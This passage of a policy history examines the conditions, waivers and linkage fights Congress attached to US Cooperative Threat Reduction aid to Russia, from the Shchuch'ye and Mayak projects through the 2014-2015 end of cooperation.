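New work under the program then stopped again while House and Senate negotiators argued over a longer waiver. In October, Bellona reported that no new projects or activities could begin. The Senate wanted to give the President permanent authority to waive the conditions, and the House wanted to give it for one year. They settled on three years, Kucia (2002) reported in *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*. In the meantime, the Defense Department kept existing work going with money left over from the previous year.

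Bush signed that law in December and the new waivers on January 10, 2003. The money became available on March 19, after Congress received formal notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar, Hunter Lock Horns on Threat Reduction*. The last certification had lapsed fourteen months earlier, and in that time the Defense Department had been free to commit that year's money to new work in Russia for less than two months.

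The Congressional Research Service found that the failure to certify Russia slowed the work and left large sums unspent. The administration then asked for less money to destroy long-range weapons in fiscal year 2004, partly because it still had unspent money from 2003.

Bellona named two more specific losses: the delay to fences for Russian weapons storage sites, and a Kremlin invitation to American officials that may have lapsed for good. The fences are a doubtful example, because Russia's defense ministry kept Americans out of the storage sites until February 2003.

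### Lugar's campaign to abolish the conditions

To use the waiver, the President had to certify that it was important to national security and send Congress a report. The report had to describe what the country was doing that prevented a normal certification, explain why the waiver was needed, and set out a plan for changing the country's behavior.

Bush used the waiver for Russia year after year, and also for Uzbekistan. The waivers did not entirely end the interruptions, because the conditions took effect again at the start of each fiscal year. Bush signed Russia's waiver for fiscal year 2004 on November 7, five weeks into the year, and the one for 2005 on December 6, more than nine weeks in.

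In 2004 Lugar introduced a bill to remove the conditions altogether. At Condoleezza Rice's confirmation hearing as Secretary of State in January 2005, he conceded that many of them had been "points well taken at the time," when Americans deeply distrusted Russia. But he said that in some years the conditions had substantially reduced how much work the two countries could do, according to an excerpt from the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

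Some members of Congress thought the President already had too much freedom to waive the conditions. They argued that Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran, its new missiles and its record on arms control could create threats more serious than the ones CTR was reducing. They also argued that a President who could always waive the conditions would have no reason to press Russia on these issues.

The Bush administration had defended keeping both the conditions and the waiver. It argued that strict conditions showed Russia the standard the United States expected, that the waiver kept the work going, and that Russia could never be certain the President would sign it. But on June 3, 2005, Rice wrote to Lugar endorsing the removal of the conditions, though she said the administration would consider alternatives such as a permanent waiver, according to the Arms Control Association.

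On July 21 the Senate adopted Lugar's amendment by 78 votes to 19. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 200* shows that 34 Republicans, 43 Democrats and one independent voted for it, and that all 19 opponents were Republicans. But the House had not passed anything similar, and its negotiators had the amendment removed. The final law, signed in January 2006, made the waiver permanent instead. The Senate again voted to abolish the conditions the following year, and the House again refused.

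The House dropped its opposition to repeal after Democrats won control of both chambers in the 2006 elections. Section 1811 of Public Law 110-53, which carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, repealed the conditions on August 3, 2007. The Congressional Research Service credits the repeal to that year's defense authorization bill, but the notes in the U.S. Code cite the August law.

By then the fight had lost much of its practical importance, because the President already had permanent power to waive the conditions each year and continue the work. In 2007 Congress ended the yearly report on what Russia was doing wrong and removed the risk that a President would forget or decline to sign the waiver.

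### The hardest case: the Shchuch'ye plant

The arguments for and against conditions were most evenly matched over the plant at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia. After two visits, Lugar wrote in *Eliminating the Obstacles to Nunn-Lugar* that nearly two million artillery shells and missile warheads filled with nerve agent were stored there in 14 wooden warehouses. Three of the smaller shells would fit in a briefcase, and he wrote that they could kill thousands of people.

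In a 1999 study, GAO questioned the plant's cost and how much it would do to stop chemical weapons from spreading. The House Armed Services Committee cited the study and proposed spending money on better security at the storage sites instead.

Guarding the shells was a serious alternative to destroying them. If the danger was theft, fences and guards could reduce it within months, while the plant would take years to build and years more to work through the stockpile. But the guards would have to stay for as long as the shells did. Destroying the shells would end the problem and help Russia meet its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to destroy their stocks.

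#### From a ban to six more conditions

Congress had already attached special terms to this work for fiscal years 1998 and 1999. The President had to certify either that Russia was making progress under its chemical weapons agreements with the United States and had fully declared its weapons and facilities, or that stopping the work might harm American security. In July 1999 Clinton delegated to the Secretary of Defense only the power to make the second certification. The administration apparently did not expect to be able to vouch for Russia's declarations.

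The House then won a complete ban on building the plant, which lasted through fiscal 2000 and 2001. In the second year, the Senate committee had offered to continue the funding if Russia and other countries met certain commitments. The House insisted on the ban, and the final law kept it, with only a statement that other countries should do more to help.

In December 2001 Congress approved $50 million for destroying Russian chemical weapons, including $35 million for construction. This time the Secretary of Defense had to certify six things, and the law contained no alternative. Lugar gave the position as of January 2004:

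| Condition | Position in January 2004 |
|---|---|
| Russia has given full and accurate information on the size of its stockpile | Unresolved |
| Russia commits at least $25 million a year to destroying chemical weapons | Resolved |
| Russia has a practical plan for destroying its nerve agent | Russia had promised to comply by March |
| Russian law provides for destroying all nerve agent at one site | Resolved |
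| Russia agrees to destroy or convert its production plants at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk | Resolved |
| Other countries commit themselves to paying for and building the supporting infrastructure | Resolved |

The Pentagon could not certify all this in 2002, so the plant was held up by both its own conditions and the general ones. The August waiver covered only the general conditions. At a hearing that October, Lugar quoted Norm Dicks, a House Democrat from Washington state, who blamed the delays on House Republicans, naming Duncan Hunter and Curt Weldon.

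Congress provided a separate waiver in the defense appropriations law that Bush signed on October 23. It applied to money withheld since fiscal year 2000, according to *U.S. Funds Released for Shchuch'ye* (Kucia, 2002), and Congress soon extended it to 2003. The waivers freed more than $183 million for the plant when Bush signed them in January 2003.

The House was much more reluctant to give up control over Shchuch'ye than over the rest of CTR. The general waiver ran for three years, but the one for Shchuch'ye had to be renewed almost every year, and Congress amended it four times between September 30 and November 22, 2003. In 2006 Congress extended it for several years for the first time, to the end of 2011. The 2007 law repealed the six Shchuch'ye conditions along with the general ones.

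#### The missing declaration

Russia never satisfied Washington about the size of its chemical weapons stockpile. It would not let Americans into some closed sites, which it said no longer held chemical weapons material or never had. Some Russians proposed setting the question aside. Lugar, the program's chief defender, thought it was too important for that, but he wanted the destruction of the weapons to go ahead in the meantime.

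John Spratt argued this most directly, telling Kucia that there was "nothing to be lost in destroying these stocks," whether or not Russia had declared everything. He was right, because if Russia was hiding some weapons, refusing to destroy the ones it admitted to would leave the United States facing both. The condition made sense only as a way to put pressure on Russia, which had little reason to feel pressured, because the shells at Shchuch'ye were mainly a danger to Russians and to anyone who might be attacked with stolen ones.

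One reply is that the United States helped Russia appear to comply with the treaty by paying for the plant. Later events gave this argument some support. The plant began destroying weapons in 2009, and in September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

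The House was therefore probably right to suspect that Russia was holding something back. But extending the ban would not have uncovered the hidden agent, and it would have left tons of nerve agent in wooden sheds for longer.

### The terms for the Mayak store

Congress worried that the United States was paying too much for the storage building at Mayak, and that Russia might not use it for plutonium from weapons. GAO reported in 1999 that the United States lacked clear assurances that the plutonium would come from dismantled weapons. If Russia filled the building with other plutonium, the United States would be paying to improve Russian storage without reducing Russia's arsenal.

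For fiscal year 2000, Congress prohibited spending on a second wing and held back that year's design money until Russia signed an agreement that would let the United States verify where the material came from. Before a second wing could go ahead, the Secretary of Defense also had to certify that Russia needed the space and give Congress a cost estimate.

The next year Congress capped what CTR could spend on planning, designing and building the first wing at $412.6 million, not counting security improvements. The administration had once hoped to limit the American share of the whole project to $275 million. In 2002 Congress banned CTR money for a second wing in any year.

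These terms controlled the cost, which Congress could do without Russia's help, but they did not produce the agreement. The two governments had not completed one after more than eight years of negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Russia began loading the first wing in 2006 without one. By then the United States had paid for the building and had little left to withhold.

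An earlier condition, set by a 1993 law, barred help with building the Mayak store until the President certified that Russia was committed to ending its separation of weapon-grade plutonium from spent reactor fuel and was taking all practical steps to do so. This was difficult because Russia's three remaining plutonium reactors also supplied heat and electricity to the areas around Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk. In 1994 Russia agreed to shut them by 2000 if the two countries could replace the energy.

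The replacement was slow and expensive, and in fiscal years 2000 and 2001 Congress prohibited CTR from paying for the fossil-fuel plants that would have let Russia close the reactors. The project later moved to the Energy Department, which received funding for it, and was almost finished by fiscal year 2010. Russia had been willing to make the promise that the law required in 1993, but could not keep it without another source of heat.

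### Whether the conditions changed what Russia did

The general conditions produced no known change in Russian policy. The best test is the stoppage of 2002, when the United States carried out its threat. Two years later, Russia still had not given a chemical declaration that Washington accepted, and four military biological facilities were still refusing to cooperate with CTR, according to Lugar. Some Russian leaders denied that the Soviet Union had ever had a biological weapons program. Belarus's government also did not become less repressive after the country lost its certification.

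There is a better case that the Shchuch'ye conditions influenced Russia. Within about two years of the law, Russia or its foreign partners had met four of the six. Russia could satisfy those four with a budget line, a statute or a signature, and Americans could easily check them. But Russia wanted the plant and had treaty obligations, and it had presented a plan for destroying its stockpile in September 2001, three months before Congress set the terms. The conditions may have hurried Russia along, but it is hard to credit them with more, especially since the waiver had released the money a year before Lugar drew up his list.

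This record suggests that the loose conditions of the 1990s let the work continue but made certification somewhat less honest, since the President certified commitments that his own officials had reason to doubt. The program's survival also depended on each new administration reading two words generously. When one administration read them strictly, CTR stopped within a year of that administration taking office.

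A strict condition without a waiver puts more pressure on the recipient, but if the aid is withheld, much of the harm falls on the donor. An unguarded Russian warhead endangers the United States whether or not Russia is telling the truth about anthrax. Withholding a benefit works best when the recipient wants it more than the donor does, and the United States often wanted warhead security more than Russia did.

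The strict condition with a waiver was the best of the three for the program as a whole. It kept the work going and required the President to tell Congress in writing what Russia was doing wrong, which the Clinton certifications had tended to play down. It gave Washington little leverage, because Moscow could see that Bush signed the waiver every year, but the stoppage had already shown that the leverage was small.

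Narrow conditions on a single project were worth having even without a waiver, provided they concerned something the project could not work without. The heptyl plant at Krasnoyarsk is an example. If Congress had required a promise of the fuel from Russia before construction began, and Russia had refused, the United States would have lost only a plant it did not need.

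## Tying the money to Russia's other policies

Some House members went much further than setting conditions on a single project, proposing to stop CTR in Russia until Moscow changed policies that had little or nothing to do with the weapons the program was scrapping. Making aid for one purpose depend on the recipient's conduct in other matters is called linkage. The House approved one such proposal in 1995 and narrowly rejected a much broader one in 1996.

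A condition on aid is linkage if the project would still succeed even if the recipient broke the condition. Requiring Russia to promise fuel for the Krasnoyarsk plant would have been a condition on the work itself, because the plant needed the fuel. Refusing to pay for a fence around a warhead store until Russian troops leave Moldova is linkage, because the fence keeps thieves out whether or not the troops leave.

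The six conditions in the 1991 law included requirements related to the destruction work, such as helping Americans verify the destruction they paid for, and unrelated ones, such as respecting human rights. Compliance with arms control agreements could be related or unrelated, depending on the project. A breach of the chemical weapons treaty is relevant to work on a plant that destroys nerve agent, but not to work on a missile silo.

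According to the Congressional Research Service, almost everyone in the debate agreed that the aid should depend in some way on the recipients' policies, but they disagreed about which policies should count and how high the standard should be.

### Dornan's condition on biological weapons

On June 13, 1995, the House began amending the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 1996. Robert Dornan, a California Republican, chaired a subcommittee of the National Security Committee. He offered an amendment that barred the use of that year's CTR money in Russia until the President certified in writing that Russia had ended its offensive biological weapons program. It gave the President no power to waive the requirement.

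Dornan had described his evidence earlier that day, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995). He cited press reports about Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had worked with about 400 other scientists at Biopreparat, a germ weapons organization. Pasechnik claimed that Russia had developed a "super plague" that could kill half the people in a major city in a week. Dornan also cited 1993 testimony by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, that the agency believed the Russian military was continuing the work without the knowledge of Russia's civilian leaders.

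Gates's testimony supported the charge but weakened the case for threatening to withhold the aid. The threat might have given Russia's civilian leaders a reason to look for the program, but they were unable to find it and so could not have shut it down.

The American Foreign Policy Council, a research organization in Washington, made a fuller case for the amendment in a paper, which Souder (1995) reprinted for other members of Congress in *American Foreign Policy Council Report Poses Questions*. The council argued that the United States had given Moscow little incentive to account for its germ weapons, let alone abandon them, and that making all of the aid conditional would provide one. It called the amendment measured because it left the program's funding intact.

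Dornan also insisted that he was not stopping or reducing the aid. His opponents replied that, because Russia had been slow to dismantle its biological and chemical weapons programs, the amendment would in practice cut off aid that had helped remove 2,800 warheads from missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut*.

The opponents were right about the immediate effect. If Russia was still developing germ weapons, as Dornan's own evidence suggested, the President could not honestly certify that it had stopped. New spending in Russia would therefore end as soon as the law took effect, and could not resume until he could make that certification.

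The House adopted the amendment by 244 votes to 180, according to the daily digest in the Congressional Record (1995). The conference committee then changed it, and Dornan complained the following year that the conference had "gutted" it.

### Solomon's ten conditions

Gerald Solomon made a much broader attempt on May 15, 1996, in the debate in which he and others argued that the aid freed money for the Russian military. He thought the existing law was too vague because it asked only whether Russia was "committed" to arms control. "Either they are complying or they are not complying," he said. His amendment would have made the President certify ten things about Russia's actual conduct:

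| Russia had to | Main difficulty in certifying it |
|---|---|
| Comply with all arms control agreements | American officials already had doubts about biological and chemical weapons |
| Develop no offensive chemical or biological weapons | A civilian drug industry can hide such work |
| Stop all construction and operations at the Yamantau complex | Russia was still building it |
| Stop modernizing its nuclear arsenal | Russia was building a new missile |
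| Stop all offensive military operations in Chechnya | The war was still going on |
| Make continual progress in withdrawing troops from Moldova, and give no military help to forces in its Transdniestra region | Secret military help is hard to rule out |
| Have its troops in Kaliningrad respect the territory of Lithuania and other neighbors | Probably the least difficult, since troops crossing a border are visible |
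| Make no attempt to diminish the independence of other former Soviet states | The President would have to judge Russia's intentions |
| Give Cuba no intelligence, and no help with the listening post at Lourdes | Governments share intelligence in secret |
| Supply nothing that could help Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Cuba or any state sponsor of terrorism acquire weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons | Russia was selling nuclear reactors to Iran, according to Duncan Hunter |

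The second column is a judgment based mainly on what members said in the debate, which the Congressional Record prints along with the amendment's text.

None of the ten conditions concerned how Russia used American equipment or whether a project was working. The amendment required the President to certify that Russia had met all ten each time Congress appropriated money, and it contained no waiver.

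The amendment would have made aid to Belarus, as well as to Russia, depend entirely on Russian conduct. John Spratt told the House that the money in that year's bill would help destroy ten mobile launch pads in Belarus.

Solomon's amendment exempted Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and he said that 40 percent of the program would therefore continue. Lee Hamilton was wrong when he told the House that the amendment would stop the denuclearization of those two countries.

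Supporters of the conditions were also careless with some of their evidence. Kaliningrad belongs to Russia, as stated in the amendment, but Christopher Cox, a California Republican, defended the condition on Kaliningrad by saying that Russia had twice as many troops on Lithuania's "sovereign soil" as the United States had in all of Europe.

#### The members who agreed with Solomon and voted no

After the debate, the chairman held a voice vote and announced that the ayes seemed to have won. Ronald Dellums demanded a recorded vote, and the amendment lost by 202 votes to 220.

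Many of those opponents said they shared Solomon's aims. Ike Skelton, a Missouri Democrat known for supporting defense spending, agreed with the goals but thought the President would have to certify things that were "absolutely impossible for him to certify." Joseph Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported almost every goal on the list but said the program was the wrong way to pursue them. Jane Harman, a California Democrat, wanted to raise the issues with Russia directly.

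Norman Sisisky, a Virginia Democrat, said that he had voted for the idea the year before and agreed with virtually everything Solomon said about Russia. He had changed his vote because Russia was about to hold a presidential election and he feared that President Clinton would veto the whole defense bill over the amendment. Clinton had vetoed the first version of the previous year's bill, according to the Congressional Record. Sisisky hoped to return to the subject that summer in a separate bill.

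Gene Taylor had also supported Solomon in the past. He now said he would vote no until Solomon dropped the demands that he knew Russia would not meet.

As a compromise, John Murtha asked members to defeat the amendment and have the conference committee write restrictions that the President could satisfy. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, also voted no, although, according to Souder, he had called for hearings on the program the year before.

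Solomon won 42 fewer votes than Dornan had, probably in part because he set more conditions. Dornan had asked members to oppose only germ weapons. Dellums told the House that Solomon's version was "more dangerous" than Dornan's. The Russian election may have mattered too. Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, asked how it could help the United States to abandon a joint disarmament effort just as Russians were deciding whether to return to communism. Solomon answered that Russian policy had turned hostile under Yeltsin, and that the administration therefore worried too much about whether the communists would win.

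### Whether the aid gave Washington leverage

Supporters of linkage wanted to put pressure on Russia, and they also objected to the message the aid sent. Hunter said the amendment would hold Russia's "feet to the fire," and Dornan's supporters had described his condition as an incentive. Solomon called aid without such conditions a cornerstone of "unremitting appeasement." Floyd Spence, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the National Security Committee, said Clinton's certifications gave Moscow the wrong signal and might encourage it to break its agreements.

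A threat to withhold aid can be worth making even if it may fail. Suppose the work the aid pays for is worth B to the United States after subtracting its cost, and a change in Russian policy would be worth a further G. Unconditional aid yields B. If the United States makes aid conditional on that change, it gets B + G if Russia complies and nothing if Russia refuses. If the probability that Russia complies is p, conditional aid yields p × (B + G) on average, which is better than unconditional aid only when p is greater than B / (B + G).

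If the policy change is worth as much as the work, Russia has to be more likely than not to comply. If the change is worth four times as much, a chance above one in five is enough. The formula overstates the cost of a brief suspension, because most of the work could resume later, but it understates the cost if someone steals a weapon in the meantime.

Solomon could reasonably argue that G, the gain if Russia complied, was large. He told the House that Russian arms sales to countries such as Iran and Libya threatened Americans at home and abroad. If stopping CTR could have prevented Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, a delay in scrapping some missiles would have been a minor harm by comparison. His case was weaker on whether Russia would comply.

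#### What the aid was worth to Russia

Opponents of tying the aid to Russia's other policies argued that around $400 million a year was too little to give the United States much influence, according to the Congressional Research Service. They also expected Russia to give up the aid rather than change policies it thought its security required.

The war in Chechnya had cost as much as 25 years of aid to Russia, by Solomon's own figures. Russia was therefore unlikely to abandon the war to keep the aid, and Solomon wanted nine other concessions for the same money.

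The aid was probably worth even less to Russia than it cost the United States. Its value to the Russian government was the money the government saved plus whatever importance it gave to the work. The savings were probably largest for launcher equipment and small for security at nuclear sites.

A serious problem for linkage was that the United States had less leverage over Russia where its aid did more good. The best version of Solomon's amendment would have withheld only the aid for launchers that Russia was going to destroy anyway, but his actual amendment would also have stopped the Defense Department's work on guarding warheads.

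The American Foreign Policy Council gave one reason to think Russia badly needed the aid. A Russian military spokesman had said that 90 of the country's 154 silos for SS-18 missiles would hold the new missile that Americans called the SS-27. The council argued that Russia could not deploy the new missiles within the START limits until it had scrapped the old ones, which CTR was helping it to do. If Russia had needed help to clear the silos, Washington could have used the aid to bargain over the new missile. But GAO had already found that Russia could eliminate its launchers without help, so withholding the aid would probably have delayed the SS-27 only a little.

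#### Whether a President could certify a negative

Dellums gave two examples of conditions that no President could certify. A country with a drug industry can make germ weapons in ordinary-looking laboratories, so a President could not be certain that Russia was making none. A President also could not know whether Russia was giving Cuba intelligence.

This objection is stronger than the complaint that Russia was breaking the conditions, because a condition gives a country no reason to comply if it cannot prove that it has complied. If Russia had met the condition on Chechnya by halting its offensive, Americans could have seen that. But if Russia had closed its last germ weapons laboratory, the President might still have been unable to certify it, and the aid would have remained frozen.

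Supporters of linkage could answer that Presidents often act on uncertain intelligence. For a President to do so here, the law's wording would have had to allow for judgment, for example by calling for a finding that the United States had no credible evidence of a program. Solomon was trying to remove that kind of flexibility from the law.

Dornan could also have demanded access for inspectors instead of proof that the program had ended. Russia had agreed at a summit in May 1995 to let Americans inspect a handful of biological facilities within three months, although the council dismissed this as a token concession. American officials could easily have told whether the inspections took place.

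Another demand was that Russia stop modernizing its nuclear arsenal. Dellums pointed out that the United States was modernizing its own, within treaty limits. Russia was unlikely to accept a restriction that Americans would not accept for themselves, especially for a sum Dellums called "pennies" beside the American defense budget.

#### Who would have lost more from a cutoff

Secretary of Defense William Perry wrote that he shared the concerns behind Solomon's amendment but that shutting down the program would "severely damage our security." Kennedy compared linkage to shooting off one's own toes to show a gunman how tough one is. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, predicted that within a year or two members would be asking for more defense spending because the Russian nuclear threat had not shrunk.

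All three overstated CTR's effect on launchers by assuming that it was responsible for most of the disarmament in Russia. Their argument was much stronger for warhead security. Without the aid, Russia would have lost some equipment that it had not planned to buy, while Americans would have faced a greater risk that someone would steal a bomb.

In his reply about the "bad guys", Dellums used Solomon's list against him. Solomon meant each item to show that Russia was hostile. But a hostile country's missiles are more dangerous than a friendly one's, so bad conduct alone was a poor reason to stop disarming Russia.

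The argument about signals is harder to test, because nobody knows how Moscow would have interpreted a cutoff in 1996. Russia fought in Chechnya while it was receiving aid, so the aid clearly did not ensure good behavior. When the United States stopped new work in 2002, Russia did not change its policy on biological weapons either. Spence had a fair point that a President who certifies what his own officials doubt makes American standards look less serious. But Congress could have fixed that by requiring an honest report on Russia's conduct, without stopping the work.

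### Why House majorities rarely became law

Solomon did not expect his ten conditions to become law as written. He told members that if the House adopted the amendment, negotiators could pick out the most important conditions, and that otherwise the conference would discuss none of them. Hunter assured the House that there would still be some Nunn-Lugar money "when the smoke clears." A vote for the amendment was therefore partly a vote for a bargaining position, and some of the 202 members who voted for it probably did not want the program in Russia to end.

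The same was probably true in 1995. A member could vote with Dornan, take credit for opposing germ warfare, and rely on the conference committee to keep the program going. That September, Mark Souder, an Indiana Republican, complained that the conference on the defense appropriations bill had raised the House's figure for Nunn-Lugar by $100 million. He contrasted the increase with a House committee's vote, the day before he spoke, to end a subsidy on the interest American students owed after leaving school.

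The funding record shows how often the House lost. The figures, in millions of dollars, cover only the Defense Department's program and come from the Congressional Research Service:

| Fiscal year | Request | House | Senate | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1997 | 327.9 | 302.9 | 364.9 | 364.9 |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 284.7 | 382.2 | 382.2 |
| 1999 | 442.4 | 414.4 | 440.4 | 440.4 |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 444.1 | 475.5 | 475.5 |
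| 2001 | 458.4 | 433.4 | 458.4 | 433.4 or 443.4 |
| 2002 | 403.0 | 403.0 | 403.0 | 403.0 |
| 2003 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 416.7 |
| 2004 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 450.8 |

The Congressional Research Service gives two final figures for 2001. The higher one is more likely to be correct, because the service also describes the $403 million for 2002 as a cut of $40 million.

From 1997 through 2001 the House voted to cut the requests by a total of $206.9 million. The conference committee adopted the Senate's total every year through 2000, and in 2001 the House got at most $25 million of its cuts. After that the two chambers approved the same totals but argued about how to divide the money.

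Some of the House's cuts had little to do with Russia's behavior. In 1996 the National Security Committee cut $20 million from the Mayak store, because earlier money was still available, along with about $4 million from chemical weapons work and $1 million from overhead. The House made a more serious cut for 1998, refusing money to store nuclear weapons securely, convert the reactors that produced plutonium and destroy chemical weapons.

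The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons why the Senate supported CTR more than the House did. The House had historically been less willing to vote for foreign assistance, and many of its members saw CTR as foreign assistance. The Senate also had active sponsors in Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, later joined by Pete Domenici, who kept working for the program and each knew it well enough to answer objections from colleagues who knew less about it.

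Senators also seem to have worried more about where Russian weapons might go than about what Russia might do. On June 27, 1996, six weeks after the House vote on Solomon's amendment, Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed an amendment on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He told the Senate that the country could no longer treat the problem as hypothetical, citing North Korea's missiles and Iraq's germ weapons (Congressional Record, 1996). A senator who feared that such countries would buy or steal Russian material would want it guarded despite Russia's misconduct.

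The conference procedure also helped the Senate, since few House Republicans were likely to vote against a whole defense bill, including military pay, over the loss of a condition on a tiny part of it.

House members proposed broad linkage again in the debate on the fiscal year 1998 bill. Their proposals in those two years covered Russia's plan to sell short-range missiles to China, as well as the subjects on Solomon's list. Neither year's final law included broad linkage.

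### What the opponents won

Opponents were much more successful when they targeted particular uses of the money. They won the bans on officers' housing, environmental cleanup and defense conversion, and they delayed the plant at Shchuch'ye for years. They also won reports to Congress on recipients' compliance with arms control agreements and on the program's multiyear plans.

The defense act for fiscal year 1999 came closest to Dornan's amendment among the final laws that the Congressional Research Service describes. It blocked spending on chemical and biological weapons projects until the administration certified either that Russia was complying with the agreements on those weapons or that the projects served national security. The condition did not apply to nuclear work, so a dispute about biological weapons could hold up a biological weapons project without stopping the Defense Department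 from guarding warheads.

Even the Senate had some sympathy with the critics. During debate on the fiscal year 2000 bill, it asked the administration to tell Congress whenever Russia wanted the United States to pay a larger share of a project's cost. It also required new certifications on arms control compliance and weapons modernization.

The House won another partial victory for fiscal year 2003, when the administration asked for $133.6 million for Shchuch'ye. The House argued that the project could not absorb so much in one year and that Russia did not seem committed to destroying its chemical weapons. The final law gave the plant $50 million and let the administration spend the other $83.6 million on storing and eliminating nuclear weapons. That money could go back to the plant if Russia fully disclosed its chemical stockpile. The next year the House tried to cut the plant's $200.3 million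 to $171.5 million and to tie the money to contributions from Russia and other countries, but the conferees approved the full sum without those restrictions.

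## Funding after Russia became an open adversary

The agreement that allowed CTR projects in Russia expired in June 2013, and nine months later Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. Russia was also far richer than in 1996, when Gerald Solomon told the House that it could pay for its own disarmament. These changes made it much easier to argue that Russia was hostile and could afford the work. By the end of 2014, Congress and the Russian government had each moved to stop most of the remaining projects.

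### How the work in Russia ended

The two governments replaced the old agreement with a narrower one. It let the Energy Department keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, but ended projects with the Russian Defense Ministry, according to Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015). The two sides had scheduled many of the Rosatom projects to continue through 2018.

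The United States was already planning to stop paying for Russia's nuclear security systems. Congress had set January 1, 2013, as the date by which Russia should maintain them on its own. GAO thought the Energy Department was unlikely to meet that deadline, and Congress moved it to January 1, 2018.

After Russia took Crimea, the Energy Department slowed several joint projects with Rosatom, according to the Pulitzer Center. The House passed a defense authorization bill that barred the Defense Department from CTR work with Russia and the Energy Department from funding "any contact, cooperation, or transfer of technology" with Russia on nuclear security. Both bans included waivers, according to the Arms Control Association.

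The appropriations law that President Obama signed on December 16, 2014, withheld all $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear material security in Russia, according to *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia* (Reif 2015). Earlier that month, the department's program had seemed safe. The House Armed Services Committee had cut its main budget line for protecting nuclear material abroad from the requested $305.5 million to $129.1 million, but the conference committee restored the figure to $294.6 million, according to *Congress Reaffirms Support for Preventing Theft of Russian Nuclear Material* (Roth 2014), published on December 5.

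In the 1990s the Senate usually won these funding disputes. This time a Senate subcommittee approved about $825 million for the two Energy Department programs involved, well above the $638 million request, but the final law matched the House's approach and gave them $597 million.

The defense authorization law barred CTR spending in Russia after fiscal year 2015 unless Congress specifically authorized it. The negotiators explained that "securing and destroying nuclear weapons and nuclear material is now a Russian responsibility." Russia's finances made that position far more reasonable in 2014 than in 1996.

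The House still could not pass a law that broadly tied funding to Russia's conduct. Its bill would have blocked money for American nuclear cuts under the New START treaty until Russia met several conditions, including respect for Ukraine's sovereignty over all Ukrainian territory. The final law only asked the Defense Department to report on why the treaty still served American security.

Russia made its own decision that month to end cooperation at Rosatom's sites, and its officials informed their American counterparts in Moscow. A Stanley Foundation paper confirms that Moscow gave notice that most joint projects would end on December 31.

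Russia's refusal did more than the vote in Congress to stop the work in 2015. About $100 million from earlier years was still available, and a Senate aide told Reif that this was enough to finish existing projects and start new ones. At one site, the Energy Department had agreed to spend $1 million to move the guards' building so they could respond faster, and $300,000 on new software for the alarm station. The department had already set the money aside, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing.

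Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert, told PRI (2015) that it was no longer politically possible in Moscow to say that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material." Russian officials had insisted for years that they could pay for the work themselves, and did so more often after Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, according to Bellona. Rosatom said it would resume cooperation only on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect." Former senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar called Russia's decision short-sighted.

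Supporters of linkage in the 1990s had hoped that Russia would change its policies to keep the aid, but in 2014 Russia gave up the aid without being asked to change anything. Although it might have behaved differently in 1996, when it needed the money more, the episode supports those who doubted that the aid gave Washington much leverage.

### The bans and their waivers

Congress enacted separate restrictions for the two departments and later tightened the Energy Department's:

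| Law | What it barred | How work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations law for fiscal year 2015 | New Energy Department nuclear security work in Russia | The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban |
| Defense authorization law for fiscal year 2015 | CTR work in Russia after that year | Congress had to authorize it specifically |
| Defense authorization laws from fiscal year 2017 | New Energy Department nuclear security work in Russia | The Secretary could waive the ban only to address an urgent nuclear threat in Russia, and the Secretaries of Defense and State had to agree |

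At first the Secretary of Energy only had to tell Congress that a waiver was in the national security interest, explain why, and wait 15 days, but no Secretary had used the waiver by February 2020, when GAO reviewed the program. A waiver after 2014 would have released money that Russia did not want, unlike President Bush's yearly waivers of the old CTR conditions, which Congress repealed in 2007.

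The Energy Department decided that technical exchanges did not count as assistance under the ban if Russia shared the cost and both countries benefited. On that basis it kept helping Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, including with 11 regulations on subjects such as the security of nuclear material in transit.

The Energy Department's ban lapses unless Congress renews it. Nikitin (2024), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, confirmed that appropriations laws had barred certain spending in Russia since fiscal year 2015 and still allowed a waiver. Given that record, the ban is probably in force in 2026. The Defense Department's ban, as Reif describes it, needs no renewal, so it should still apply unless Congress has repealed it.

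The bans did harm even though Russia had already refused the money. In 2019 the Energy Department told Congress that it could not directly monitor the security of Russian nuclear material because it could not sign new contracts. American officials also said that the ban discouraged people on both sides from staying in touch. But GAO could not tell whether lifting it would restore any cooperation, because the Russian government declined to be interviewed.

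### What Russia did when the money stopped

The break offers a rough test of the fungibility argument. If American aid had replaced Russian money, Russia should have started paying for the work when the aid ended. If the aid had paid for things Russia did not want to buy, that work should have stopped and the equipment started to wear out.

In February 2015 an Energy Department spokesman told Arms Control Today that Russia would pay for the security work the department had been planning. Americans had little chance to check whether the work was done. Upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were unfinished. At one site, workers had not fully installed several kilometers of fencing, guard towers and sensors. The site planned to finish the installation, but the American team never got to see whether it did.

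GAO interviewed American officials, laboratory staff and six outside experts, and found no reliable figure for what Russia was spending. Some, relying on their own experience and conversations with Russian officials, thought that Russia was generally paying enough. Others doubted that it had replaced the American money. GAO agreed with the doubters in its summary, but the views it reported from the interviews were more evenly divided. Those interviewed generally agreed that funding varied by site. One expert said that sites with their own income, for example from selling medical isotopes, could pay for more.

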